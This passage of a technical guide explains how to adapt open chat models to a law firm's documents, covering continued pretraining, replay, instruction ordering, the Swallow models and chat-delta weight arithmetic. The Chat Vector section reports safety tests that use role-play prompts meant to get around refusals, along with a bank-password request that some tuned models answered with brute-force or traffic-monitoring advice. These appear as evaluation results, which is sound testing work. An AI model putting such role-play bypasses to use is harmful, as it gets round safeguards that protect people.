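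$$G=\alpha\,G_{\text{plasticity}}+(1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{stability}}$$

The plasticity part fits the new text, and the stability part preserves what the model could already do, including following instructions in test questions. The medical documents contain enough ordinary language to provide some stability, but the plasticity part is stronger at first. As old abilities decline, errors on ordinary language grow, which strengthens the stability part until the scores recover.

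Two observations fit this account. Common-sense scores followed the same V-shape, and the layers nearest the model's output, which the researchers associate with task skills, changed more slowly at first than those nearest its input. But the researchers did not measure the two parts of the update separately. The rising learning rate could also account for some of the drop, since their listed settings include a warm-up over the first tenth of training. In a run of 50 billion tokens, that is the same 5 billion over which scores fell.

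#### Three remedies

Guo and colleagues combined three changes:

- They trained on 5 billion tokens several times instead of on 50 billion once, so that the text was new to the model only in the first pass.
- They chose the passages that most resembled medical encyclopedia entries, using a small word-sequence model to rank them by perplexity.
- They copied the proportions of OpenLlama's original training mix, with medical text in place of the general web pages that made up 82 percent of it.

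OpenLlama-3B's medical average rose from 36.2 to 40.7 percent after four passes totaling 20 billion tokens, 40 percent of the original budget. The single pass through 50 billion tokens reached only 37.4 percent. In law, the multi-pass approach raised the average from 35.5 to 39.7 percent, compared with 37.4 percent for the single pass.

These gains start from a low base, since OpenLlama-3B began at about 25 percent on three of the four medical tests, which is what guessing among four options would give. The paper also lists two different learning rates for this model, so the remedies may not account for all of the improvement. Replay alone, at two general tokens for every ten medical ones, reached 39.5, though it needed the full budget.

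The results on a stronger model are mixed. When Guo and colleagues applied the remedies to the Llama 3 base model with 8 billion weights, its medical scores dipped slightly, which they suspect is because Meta has not published its training mix. After instruction tuning, the model, called Llama-3-Physician, averaged 74.1 percent on four medical tests, against 68.5 for Meta's own chat model. Nearly all of that lead came from one test, MedMCQA, where it scored 80.2 against 57.1. The two models tied on MedQA, another medical exam, and Meta's was ahead on the medical parts of MMLU, so the lead probably does not reflect a broad gain in medical knowledge.

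For the law firm, the main danger is stopping at the wrong time. A single pass through 2 billion tokens could end before scores recover, and a trial on 100 million tokens could make continued pretraining look worse than it is. Repeating the files would help up to a point. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a subset of 1 billion tokens did well at first but soon overfitted, learning the particular passages at the expense of its test scores. The firm should test its model after every pass and keep the best version.

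### Mixing instructions into the domain text

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mix-CPT* that ordinary continued pretraining makes a model memorize documents without giving it practice in using them. They move most of the instruction data into the pretraining stage, where the model trains on domain documents, general instructions with their answers, and the preferred answers from preference data, all as plain text without a chat template. The method doesn't require anyone to write instructions about the domain.

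The method adds a second loss to limit forgetting. At each position, the original base model scores every token in the vocabulary. If the highest-scoring token is "delivery" but the document's next token is "performance", the method swaps the two scores and leaves all others unchanged. The new model is then trained both to match the resulting probabilities and to predict the true token. This corrects the original model's error while keeping most of its other predictions.

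A short format-alignment stage follows, with the template restored. The 2024 preprint of *Mix-CPT* used about 326,000 instruction examples and 64,000 preference pairs in pretraining, then reused 10,000 of the examples and 5,000 of the pairs for format alignment. The easiest examples worked best in this last stage in the preprint, but the hardest worked best in the 2025 version, which measured difficulty differently. The choice of examples is therefore less certain than the idea of a short final stage.

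Jiang, Li and colleagues compared Mix-CPT with the usual sequence on two base models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and three domains, Wikipedia, mathematics and code. Mix-CPT had the higher overall average in five of the six cases, by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The usual sequence was half a point ahead for Llama 3 trained on code. The differences were larger before any chat tuning. Ordinary training on code cut Qwen2's average from 56.0 to 49.6, while Mix-CPT kept it at 55.7. In all six cases, mixing in the instructions accounted for more of the benefit than the swapped scores did, so a team could adopt that simpler half of the method first.

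The medical results are similar. After ordinary continued pretraining, Llama 3's score on PubMedQA, a test about research abstracts, fell from 59.8 to 56.7, and its score on a set of hard math problems fell from 18.0 to 5.9. With Mix-CPT, the scores were 63.4 and 16.6.

### Questions before documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, changed the order more radically. To measure how many facts a model can recall from new documents, they collected Wikipedia articles about 2023 films, which Llama 2 had mostly not seen. They had a language model write roughly five questions for each article. They set aside 256 articles as the new material and used the other 1,720, with their questions, for practice.

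The usual order is to train on all the articles and then on the practice questions. Pre-instruction-tuning starts with the practice questions and the articles that answer them, then trains on the new articles. The table shows the percentage of questions about the new articles that each model answered exactly right.

| Training, in order | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
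|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| New articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| All articles and practice questions mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions with their articles, then new articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| None, but with the right article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

A further version, which began with the practice questions alone before adding their articles, raised the smaller model's score to 48.1.

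In the usual order, the smaller model trained on the articles until its perplexity on them was close to 1, meaning it could predict their text almost perfectly, but it still answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly. Jiang, Sun and colleagues think this is because documents put many facts in each passage and often leave the subject unstated. For example, an article about *Oppenheimer* names the editor without repeating the film's title. A model already trained on questions may learn to associate such a fact with the film a user will ask about.

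The researchers ruled out the simpler explanation that the usual order does badly because training on the questions makes the model forget the articles. Repeating the new articles during the question stage did not help. The benefit also carried over to other subjects. When the practice material came from outside film, the smaller model scored 36.9, against 23.6 in the usual order. However, all the questions test recall of single facts, and nearly all the articles come from Wikipedia.

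The last row of the table supports the law firm's plan to begin with retrieval, because a model with no additional training that was given the right article did far better than any model answering without it.

### Is there a general rule about order?

In the film experiments, Jiang, Sun and colleagues began with base models and taught them to answer short factual questions. They did not test conversation, refusals or complex instructions, so the results are not evidence for training a chat model on documents. The models struggled to keep even the question format after several passes through raw documents, and the team had to add 64 question-and-answer pairs to the document-only run to preserve it.

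The effect of order also depended on how the researchers arranged the material. When they grouped all repetitions of an article's questions together, putting the questions before the article gave 38.2 percent and putting them after it gave 27.2 percent. When they spread the repetitions over three passes, the gap shrank, with 45.9 percent for questions first and 43.2 percent for the article first. Much of the improvement came from returning to both kinds of material several times.

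Both designs support a narrower claim, that the model should see questions and answers before or during its training on documents, not only afterwards. *Mix-CPT* still puts the chat template and preference tuning last, and pre-instruction-tuning would need a chat stage after it to produce an assistant. The law firm could write questions about a few thousand representative files, train on those questions and files together, continue with the remaining files, and train conversational behavior last. None of these studies tested that full sequence.

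### What an outside team cannot rebuild

Jiang, Li and colleagues also tuned the Llama 3 and Qwen2 base models on public instruction and preference data without any domain training. Their tuned Llama 3 averaged 55.9, against 65.0 for Meta's official chat model. Their tuned Qwen2 averaged 66.8, against 71.7 for the official version. These gaps of 9 and 5 points are several times larger than the differences between Mix-CPT and the usual sequence. The tuned Llama 3 scored 11 points lower than Meta's model in conversation and about 20 points lower in both mathematics and code.

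*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports a similar result for Llama 2, whose official chat version outperformed every model the researchers tuned. They attribute this to either Meta's reinforcement learning or its larger and better instruction data, but can't tell which. Even with a million instructions and a supercomputer, Colombo and colleagues found SaulLM slightly weaker than the official chat models at following general instructions.

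Instruction-tuning an adapted base model can reproduce some of the behavior of a general chat model. Cisco's assistant scored 2 points higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model on IFEval and 11 points higher on a test in which an AI judge compares answers. Weerawardhena and colleagues achieved these scores with filtered synthetic data and several rounds in which people compared the model's answers. But their assistant did worse than Meta's on MMLU and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

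The firm still lacks the developer's preference data, safety training and reinforcement learning. Public preference sets mostly compare answers from other models, so they may not cover the mistakes that the firm's model makes. Public safety data exists, but Weerawardhena and colleagues count only about 25,000 requests in the safety portion of one large collection, from NVIDIA. To repeat the reinforcement learning, the firm would also need the tasks and the reward system that scored the answers, which developers rarely release in full. Adding the chat delta instead requires none of this material.

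## Continuing to pretrain a chat model while protecting its behavior

The chat-first order makes sense when the developer hasn't published a base checkpoint, or when its post-training is too valuable to give up and too expensive to rebuild. OpenAI released only post-trained versions of its open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, and Alibaba did the same with the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3. Post-training is especially hard to rebuild for reasoning models, which learn through long reinforcement learning to write out their working (a reasoning trace) before they answer.

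Builders of specialist models already work this way. Matsuo Lab (2026), a research group at the University of Tokyo, made medical models by further training GPT-OSS 120B and two other open models on material generated from Japanese clinical guidelines, exam questions and cases.

A low learning rate and low-rank training can protect a chat model by limiting how far its weights move. The protections below instead change the training data and the loss.

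### General replay

*DACP* (2025), which describes a model for summarizing phone conversations, used 25 billion tokens of domain text and 25 billion tokens of general text from educational web pages. General text can also help a model learn the new material. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), adding it helped as much as having 1.49 times more mathematics data, but only as much as 1.09 times more code data.

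However, replaying the wrong text can harm a chat model. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama chat model with 1 billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Llama's training data is unpublished, so they replayed text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. The model then forgot more on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge than it did with no replay, probably because it had to learn two unfamiliar collections of text instead of one.

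The same text prevented nearly all the forgetting once they changed the loss. The new loss ignores which token comes next in the replayed text and penalizes the model for departing from the original chat model's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\sum_{v}p_0(v\mid h)\,\log\frac{p_0(v\mid h)}{p_\theta(v\mid h)}\right]$$

Here h is a stretch of replayed text, v runs over every token in the vocabulary, p₀ is the original model's probability, and p_θ is that of the model in training. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree, and λ sets its weight. Suppose the original model gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 0.9 and one other token 0.1. If the model in training gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence at that position is 0.23.

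A developer can get much the same effect with the ordinary next-token loss by generating the replay text with the original model. Marek and colleagues show that on such text, this loss and the KL penalty move the weights in the same direction on average. The KL penalty gives steadier updates because it uses all the probabilities at each position, but it requires running the original model alongside the new one during training. Marek and colleagues generated their replay text by giving the Llama model only the token that marks the start of a document. It produced passages resembling its pretraining data, including a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

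Replay cannot help much if the model has no room for new knowledge. In one experiment, a tiny model already trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. Larger models forgot less, which is a reason to adapt the larger of two available versions.

### Replaying the model's own conversations

Text generated without a prompt lacks the chat template, and multiple-choice tests would not show whether this matters. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested the template's effect directly in *InstructReplay*. They taught new facts to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, training each on 9,600 questions and answers drawn from either technical documents or recent biomedical articles. They then repeated the training with different kinds of replay.

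In the table, forgetting is the average drop on five general tests, in percentage points, and learning is the rise in correctly answered questions about the new facts.

| Replay | Change in IFEval | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| KL penalty on the new answers themselves | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| KL penalty on unprompted text from the original model | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
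| General requests, with a public dataset's answers | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The same requests, with the original model's answers | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| The original model's answers, with a KL penalty | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

Chat-formatted replay protects instruction following better than plain text does, and the model's own answers protect it better than answers from other sources. Training on the public answers also cut one model's MMLU score by 18 points on one subject and 12 on the other. Even when an answer is good, training on it in another model's style moves the weights away from the behavior the developer wants to keep. The KL penalty added little when the original model had written the answers, so a team can save those answers once and train on them like any other data.

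These figures come from question-and-answer training, and case files may do different damage. The new answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the models' usual answers, and the unprotected models became terse. When asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, one wrote a single sentence and capitalized part of it. Raw documents would probably make a model ramble instead. Shi and colleagues also did not test safety behavior or models with more than 4 billion weights.

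Some evidence comes from a much larger model. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, adapted NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model with 120 billion weights, to Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. Because NVIDIA has published the model's post-training data, Drayson could mix in original chat examples along with new answers from the unmodified model. Together these made up about 22 percent of the training examples. The strict IFEval score rose from 79.9 to 81.0 with reasoning switched off and stayed at 90.2 with it on. In a safety test, the adapted model completed a slightly smaller share of harmful tasks than the original. However, Drayson used low-rank training on assistant answers only, which is gentler than continued pretraining on raw text.

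### Turning documents into requests and answers

A developer can also rewrite the domain text to resemble a conversation. After seeing that training on raw text weakened a base model's ability to answer prompts, Cheng and colleagues used simple text patterns to find possible exercises in each document and appended them as reading-comprehension questions. After further tuning on biomedical tasks, their model averaged 71.5 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for the model trained on raw text. Nearly all of that lead came from one of the five tests, and the lead in finance was only 0.6 points.

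Pattern matching finds only certain kinds of question, so *Improving Domain Adaptation through Extended-Text Reading Comprehension* (2024) had ChatGPT write questions and answers about individual passages, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do the same job more cheaply across the whole collection.

*IKnow* requires no question-writing model and was designed for chat models without a published base version. It uses grammar software to turn each sentence into small exercises in the chat template, and the loss counts only the answer. From "The supplier breached the delivery clause", it could make three types:

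- Masked token: the request hides one random token, and the model supplies it.
- Masked phrase: the request hides a whole phrase, such as "the delivery clause".
- Knowledge tuples: the model extracts the subject, verb and object from the sentence, or writes a sentence from them.

The researchers tried these exercises on a Llama chat model with 3 billion weights and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion, training them on news articles and scientific papers and then asking questions about the texts. Scores measured how much the answers overlapped with reference answers. The exercises beat plain next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons. When all the weights were trained, knowledge tuples raised the Llama model's score on the news questions by about 2 points, whereas next-token training reduced it to 0.2.

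That collapse occurred in only one of the eight next-token runs. With low-rank training, next-token prediction raised the same Llama score to 37.2, while the masked-token exercise lowered it to 28.1. The two more elaborate exercises beat simple token masking in only 8 of 16 comparisons, so the chat format probably matters more than the choice of words to hide. The researchers ran each experiment once, used no model above 3 billion weights and tested only question answering, so the results are little evidence of whether a larger model would keep obeying word limits or refusing requests.

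### GPT-OSS Swallow

The Swallow Project, a Japanese academic collaboration, used several of these protections at a much larger scale. Its developer okoge-kaz says the aim was to add Japanese knowledge to OpenAI's finished models without degrading their conversation, reasoning or English. *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes continued pretraining on 400 billion tokens, followed by instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers.

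Okazaki reports in *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築*, a set of slides about the project, that simply applying continued pretraining turned reasoning models back into non-reasoning ones and greatly reduced their performance. So instead of training on documents alone, the team used a mix of 45 percent Japanese web text, 20 percent English web text, 20 percent mathematics and code, and 15 percent requests and answers with reasoning traces, which is about 60 billion of the 400 billion tokens.

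GPT-OSS 120B wrote those traces and answers, so the 120B model was trained on a replay of its own behavior, while the 20B model learned from a larger model in the same family. The team also had a language model write questions and answers from Japanese web pages, another use of the rewriting approach.

#### When to introduce the reasoning traces

The traces had to be present during continued pretraining. When the team held them back until instruction tuning, models repeated the same thought endlessly and never reached an answer on 10 to 40 percent of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Including the traces in the pretraining mix made these failures rarer, and they stayed rare after tuning. Instruction tuning then added little, because it used the same kind of data.

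Okazaki also describes an experiment in which tuning on English science and mathematics examples with reasoning traces raised a model's score on Japanese mathematics from 75.8 to 85.9 percent. When the team added Japanese conversations without traces, that score fell to 68.6 percent, while the AIME score in English kept rising. The model had learned to skip its reasoning when the question was in Japanese. A law firm that added thousands of short legal answers to its tuning data could similarly teach a model to stop reasoning about law.

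#### Gains and losses

On JamC-QA, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Japan, the finished 20B model scored 13.0 points higher than OpenAI's version, and the 120B model 11.4 points higher. Their AIME scores rose by 23.3 and 15.0 points, respectively. The 120B model lost 8.6 points on the English version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team has not found the cause but suspects its test setting, which always picked the most probable next token.

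These scores come from models that had completed all three stages, so they don't isolate the effect of continued pretraining. The project also tested a smaller model after each stage. Its knowledge of Japan improved during continued pretraining and barely changed afterwards, while reinforcement learning improved its performance on the hardest reasoning problems. The gains on JamC-QA are therefore good evidence that a chat model can absorb new knowledge in this order. The AIME gains mostly reflect the later training, which may have hidden losses from the first stage.

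Abilities missing from the mix had no such protection. tokyotech-llm's *GPT OSS Swallow 20B RL v0.1* model card (2026) warns that the team did not train the model for tool use or different levels of reasoning effort, and did not tune it for safety.

### Two starting points in Qwen3 Swallow

The same team adapted one Qwen3 model of about 30 billion weights from its base version and another from its post-trained version, which looks like a test of the two orders. The Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) gives these results after the same three stages, with 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining:

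| | Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | Qwen3 Swallow 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base model | Post-trained model |
| Average on Japanese tests | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Average on English tests | 73.2 | 79.2 |
| JamC-QA, against Alibaba's version | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| English-Japanese translation, against Alibaba's version | +7.3 | +2.6 |

The model that started from the post-trained version has the higher averages, but the two differ in architecture. The 32B model is dense, so it uses all its weights for every token. The 30B-A3B model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its parts and uses about 3 billion weights. The dense model does roughly ten times as much computation per token, so it would probably score higher from either starting point.

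Comparing each model with Alibaba's version of the same size removes some of this advantage. The 32B model matched or beat Alibaba's on many English tests, while the 30B-A3B model had a lower English average. But continued pretraining can also change which experts handle which tokens in the 30B-A3B model, a risk dense models don't have. The 30B-A3B model still learned Japanese. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) tested it right after continued pretraining and found that it beat its base version on five of seven Japanese benchmarks.

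The 8B model, which is dense and started from a base version, also failed to match Alibaba's English average. Both models that started from a base version therefore fell short in English, which fits the idea that Alibaba's post-training is hard to rebuild. But the evidence for that explanation is weak, because there is only one model for each combination of size, design and starting point.

The Swallow Project's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024) reports that the team switched from the base to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B between two releases, and the score for Japanese conversation rose from 53.3 to 55.8. The team also changed the training text, so the gain can't be attributed to the switch alone. In the next release, it kept the same pretrained model and replaced only the instruction data, and the score rose to 64.2, a much larger gain than the new starting point and new text had produced together.

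Other researchers' tests give a less favorable picture of what the Qwen3 Swallow models kept. *JOR-Bench* (2026) tests models on operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. On average, Swallow 32B scored 13.7 points below Qwen3 32B in English and 7.4 below it in Japanese, although it was well ahead on one set of hard problems. Swallow 8B trailed Qwen3 8B by 18.7 points in English and 23.5 in Japanese. Some of these differences depended on which software library the models had to use. Even so, a training mix with 20 percent mathematics and code did not protect every related skill.

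Users of the 32B model also cannot switch off its reasoning, an option the original had, according to tokyotech-llm's model card, *Qwen3 Swallow 32B RL v0.2* (2026). Drayson kept this option in Jupiter-N by including examples with and without reasoning traces.

### The medical Swallow models

The closest specialist case is a medical version of the 8B model. *ABCI 3.0開発加速利用 （2025年度）成果概要*, Sakura Internet's summary of the project, says hospitals wanted a model they could run without sending patient data outside. A law firm has the same reason to keep client files on its own machines.

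In *Medical-Qwen3-Swallow-8B*, tokyotech-llm reports training the finished reasoning model on medical literature, guidelines and questions, mixed with general data. The score on IgakuQA, drawn from Japan's medical licensing exam, rose from 65.9 to 70.9 percent, and the score on YakugakuQA, a pharmacy test, rose from 59.0 to 64.1 percent. All eight medical scores improved, though two rose by no more than 0.3 points.

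This supports the chat-first order as a way to add specialist knowledge. How much other behavior the model lost is unknown, because the team chose not to publish general test results. The card also gives no token counts or proportions, so nobody can reproduce the training.

### A token budget for the law firm

If the firm had to adapt a chat model, it could build a mix of 4 billion tokens around its 2 billion tokens of files:

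| Material | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Case files as plain text | 2.0 billion | 50% |
| Questions and answers about the files, written by the original chat model | 0.4 billion | 10% |
| General requests, answered by the original chat model | 0.6 billion | 15% |
| General English text, with some mathematics and code | 1.0 billion | 25% |

No study has tested this mix on legal text. Plain files make up half of it, a share between the 20 percent legal text of *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* and the much higher domain shares in Guo and colleagues' experiments on base models. The 15 percent share for general requests follows Swallow. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that share requires 600,000 answers, about as many as the conversations Swallow used in instruction tuning. The firm might need far fewer, since Shi and colleagues protected their models with 9,600 answers, but their training runs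 were short.

The general requests should include word limits, fixed answer formats, long conversations, commands to the document search, and requests the assistant should refuse. If the model reasons before answering, both sets of answers should keep its reasoning traces. The KL penalty is safer than the ordinary loss for the general text, which neither the firm nor the model wrote.

At the rate used earlier for a model with 8 billion weights, training on the full mix would take about 430 hours on one A100 processor, plus the time to generate the answers and calculate the penalty. The firm should first try 200 million tokens in the same proportions and compare the result with a run on the 100 million tokens of case files alone. If the protected model still ignores word limits or makes faulty searches, the firm can replace some of the general text with examples of those tasks. If the model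 keeps its behavior but learns too little about the files, the firm can cut the general text instead.

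## Adding the chat model's weight difference to an adapted base model

Training the base model on the case files gives the law firm a model that can continue a pleading but cannot hold a conversation. The developer's chat model can converse because of its post-training, and the firm can copy over those changes by adding the chat delta (the chat model's weights minus the original base model's) to its own model. This takes a few minutes of computing and requires no chat data or further training. Jindal and colleagues found that it restored instruction following in Llama 3 after training on 1 billion tokens of news. How well it works for the firm depends on how much of the delta it adds and how much training on the case files has changed the model's weights.

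### The arithmetic

The chat delta is the chat model's weights minus the base model's. The firm multiplies it by a coefficient λ and adds it to the adapted base model:

$$\Delta_{\text{chat}}=\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{adapted}}+\lambda\,\Delta_{\text{chat}}$$

In a model with only two weights, the sum looks like this:

| | First weight | Second weight |
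|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Chat model | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Chat delta | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Adapted base model | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Result at coefficient 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Result at coefficient 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.4 |

At a coefficient of 1, the same sum can be read in another way:

$$\theta_{\text{adapted}}+(\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}})=\theta_{\text{chat}}+(\theta_{\text{adapted}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

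The right-hand side is the chat model plus the domain delta. In the example, (1.3, 1.8) plus (0.1, 0.5) is again (1.4, 2.3). If the chat delta is scaled by 0.5, the two readings are no longer equivalent, because the result contains the whole domain delta but only half of the chat delta.

Adding the domain delta to the chat model still differs from training the chat model on the files. A chat model is tuned for conversation, so it assigns low probability to raw pleadings, and some of the training steps that raise that probability directly weaken its chat behavior. Training the base model involves fewer such steps, which may be why adding the delta preserves more of that behavior.

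Both changes survive only if they don't cancel each other out. In the second weight, domain training added 0.5 and the chat delta subtracts 0.2. The chat delta must also have much the same effect in the adapted model as it had in the base model. It may not, because the effect of one weight depends on the others. Suppose the two weights belong to successive layers and the model's output is their product. The delta then raises the base model's output by 0.34, from 2.0 to 2.34, but the adapted model's by 0.47, from 2.75 to 3.22. The further domain training moves the weights, the harder it is to predict the delta's effect from the developer's post-training.

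### Task vectors

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which introduced the method, calls such a difference a task vector and chooses the coefficient using held-out data. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic output fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, and the model predicted encyclopedia text almost as well as before.

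They also tested whether one model could combine several vectors. Adding the vectors for two image-classification tasks preserved, on average, 98.9 percent of the accuracy of two separate specialist models, while adding the vectors for all eight tasks preserved 91.2 percent. The cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated changes and negative for opposed ones, was usually close to zero. For the two deltas in the example above, it is −0.38.

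Another of their experiments resembles the law firm's problem. They wanted a model to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews without training on labeled ones. They took the vector from training on labeled Amazon reviews, added a vector from training on unlabeled Yelp text, and subtracted one from training on unlabeled Amazon text. The smallest model reached 89.9 percent accuracy, compared with 88.6 for Amazon training alone and 91.1 for training on labeled Yelp reviews. The arithmetic combined a skill learned from labeled data with a domain learned from raw text, although the skill was far simpler than conversation.

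### The Chat Vector experiments

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to a whole chat model. They continued pretraining the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, encyclopedia articles, government reports and similar sources. For instruction tuning, they used about 80,000 requests and answers written by GPT-4, and some translation and summarization data. They compared four ways of combining these steps with the chat delta.

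The quality scores below come from a translated version of the 80-question Vicuna benchmark. GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 10, treating its own answer as a 10. The other columns give the percentage of answers that GPT-3.5 judged unsafe on 200 prompts about insults, 200 about crime, and 1,000 that use role-play to get around a model's refusals.

| Training, in order | Quality | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crime | Unsafe, role-play |
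|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 6.13 | 66.0 | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Chat model, Chinese text, instruction tuning | 6.46 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Base model, Chinese text, chat delta | 7.03 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 23.0 |
| Base model, Chinese text, instruction tuning, chat delta | 7.37 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 32.1 |

The delta alone produced better answers than instruction tuning alone, and using both produced the best. With a system prompt (a standing instruction) before each question, using both scored 7.06 and the delta alone scored 6.04. Without a system prompt, the lead was only 0.34, which could be chance because the test had just 80 questions and an AI judge. The safety differences are too large to be chance. After ordinary instruction tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the prompts about insults, and adding the delta afterwards reduced this to 7.5 percent.

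One prompt asked how to obtain each new password from a bank system that keeps changing them. The model with ordinary tuning suggested guessing passwords by brute force, and the model that started as a chat model suggested monitoring the bank's network traffic. Both models with the delta declined to help.

The delta did not improve safety everywhere. On prompts about physical harm, the model with only the delta gave 11 unsafe answers out of 200, while the ordinarily tuned model gave 3. The model was also more vulnerable to role-play attacks with instruction tuning before the delta (32.1 percent) than with the delta alone (23.0 percent). A firm that does its own instruction tuning before adding the delta should therefore test for these attacks as well as for direct harmful requests.

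Huang and colleagues also give an example of a multi-turn conversation, a format their tuning data did not include. The user asked the model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt". The chat model that had gone through Chinese pretraining and instruction tuning failed to recall the phrase later in the conversation, while the instruction-tuned model with the delta recalled it. This is a single conversation, but it is what one would expect if the delta restores abilities that the new tuning data never covered.

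In a later experiment with 7-billion-weight models, the delta also preserved more English ability than Chinese instruction tuning did. On the English questions, the original chat model scored 7.91, the adapted base model with the delta scored 7.04, and the adapted base model with Chinese instruction tuning scored 1.64. Scores on a Chinese knowledge exam were all between 25.9 and 27.3 percent, close to what guessing among four options would give, so we can't use them to judge whether the delta disturbs domain knowledge.

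### Carrying out the addition

The firm needs three sets of weights: the original base model, the original chat model and its own adapted base model. The work goes in this order:

1. Confirm that the chat model and the adapted model descend from the same base checkpoint.
2. Check that every tensor (array of weights) has the same name and shape in all three models.
3. Subtract, multiply by the coefficient and add, one tensor at a time.
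4. Save the result with the chat model's template and end markers.
5. Repeat with several coefficients and test each result.

A model's name is a poor guide to which model it was trained from. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, note that DeepSeek trained its 8-billion-weight Llama reasoning model from the Llama 3.1 base model, but its 70-billion-weight one from the Llama 3.3 chat model. Subtracting a base model from the larger one would give a delta that contains Meta's post-training as well as DeepSeek's.

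A simple check for software errors is to add the delta to the untouched base model at a coefficient of 1, which should reproduce the chat model. This won't reveal whether the firm subtracted the wrong base model, because adding the same model back cancels the subtraction. The size of the delta is a better check for that mistake. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their official chat versions and divided the size of the change by the size of the base weights. The average ranged from 0.6 percent for a Mistral model to 15.6 percent for the smallest Llama, with Llama 3.1 8B at 4.5 percent. A firm that finds a difference of 50 percent has probably subtracted the wrong model.

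#### When the shapes don't match

If domain or language training enlarged the vocabulary, the model's embedding and output layers have more rows than the matching layers in the delta. Huang and colleagues had this problem with Breeze, a Mistral model adapted to Traditional Chinese. They left those two layers unchanged and added the rest of the delta with a coefficient of 0.5. The resulting model scored 7.77, against 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version.

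Leaving out the token layers also leaves out what the chat model learned about the markers in its template. Copying the markers' rows from the chat model would probably help, as long as the adapted model still uses the same markers. When the vocabulary has been enlarged, the delta may not be the best method. Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted chat models directly and copied some information back from the originals. Their models were better at English, conversation and instruction following than models made with a delta, and competitive in safety and the new language. The law firm can avoid the problem by keeping the original vocabulary.

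The chat delta can't be added to an adapted model that differs from the chat model in size or design. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) describes a way to turn the delta into training text instead. During generation, each candidate word scores higher if the chat model assigns it a higher probability than its base model does. The researchers show that this score approximates moving the base weights along the chat delta. A team can then train any other model on the text, although this requires training, unlike adding the delta directly.

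### Choosing the coefficient

The coefficient matters most when the model has had no instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues tested this on Chinese-LLaMA, a 13-billion-weight model that another team had adapted to Chinese. When they added the full delta, the model often answered Chinese questions in English, the main language of the original chat model.

| Chinese-LLaMA with | Quality | Safety answers in Chinese, percent | Unsafe, insults, percent |
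|---|---|---|---|
| Full delta | 7.07 | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| Half delta | 4.61 | 99.9 | 47.5 |
| Instruction tuning | 7.58 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Instruction tuning and full delta | 7.86 | 48.1 | 2.0 |
| Instruction tuning and half delta | 7.89 | 100 | 1.5 |

Halving the delta fixed the language in both cases, but without instruction tuning it also removed much of the model's ability to follow instructions and answer safely. The instruction-tuned model could already do both well enough, so half the delta was sufficient.

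An English-language assistant won't drift into the wrong language, but the same conflict could appear in its style. Adding the full delta might make the firm's model summarize a clause in the chat model's general-purpose style when the lawyers want the firm's own phrasing. The results in the table are a reason not to fix this by simply lowering the coefficient.

#### Separate coefficients for the two deltas

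Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, also scaled down the domain delta:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{domain}}+\beta\,\Delta_{\text{chat}}$$

They trained the base versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral on news articles from 2020, using a low-rank method that changes relatively few weights. Setting both coefficients to 0.5 worked well across the models. This setting averages the adapted base model and the original chat model, which gives (1.2, 2.15) in the two-weight example.

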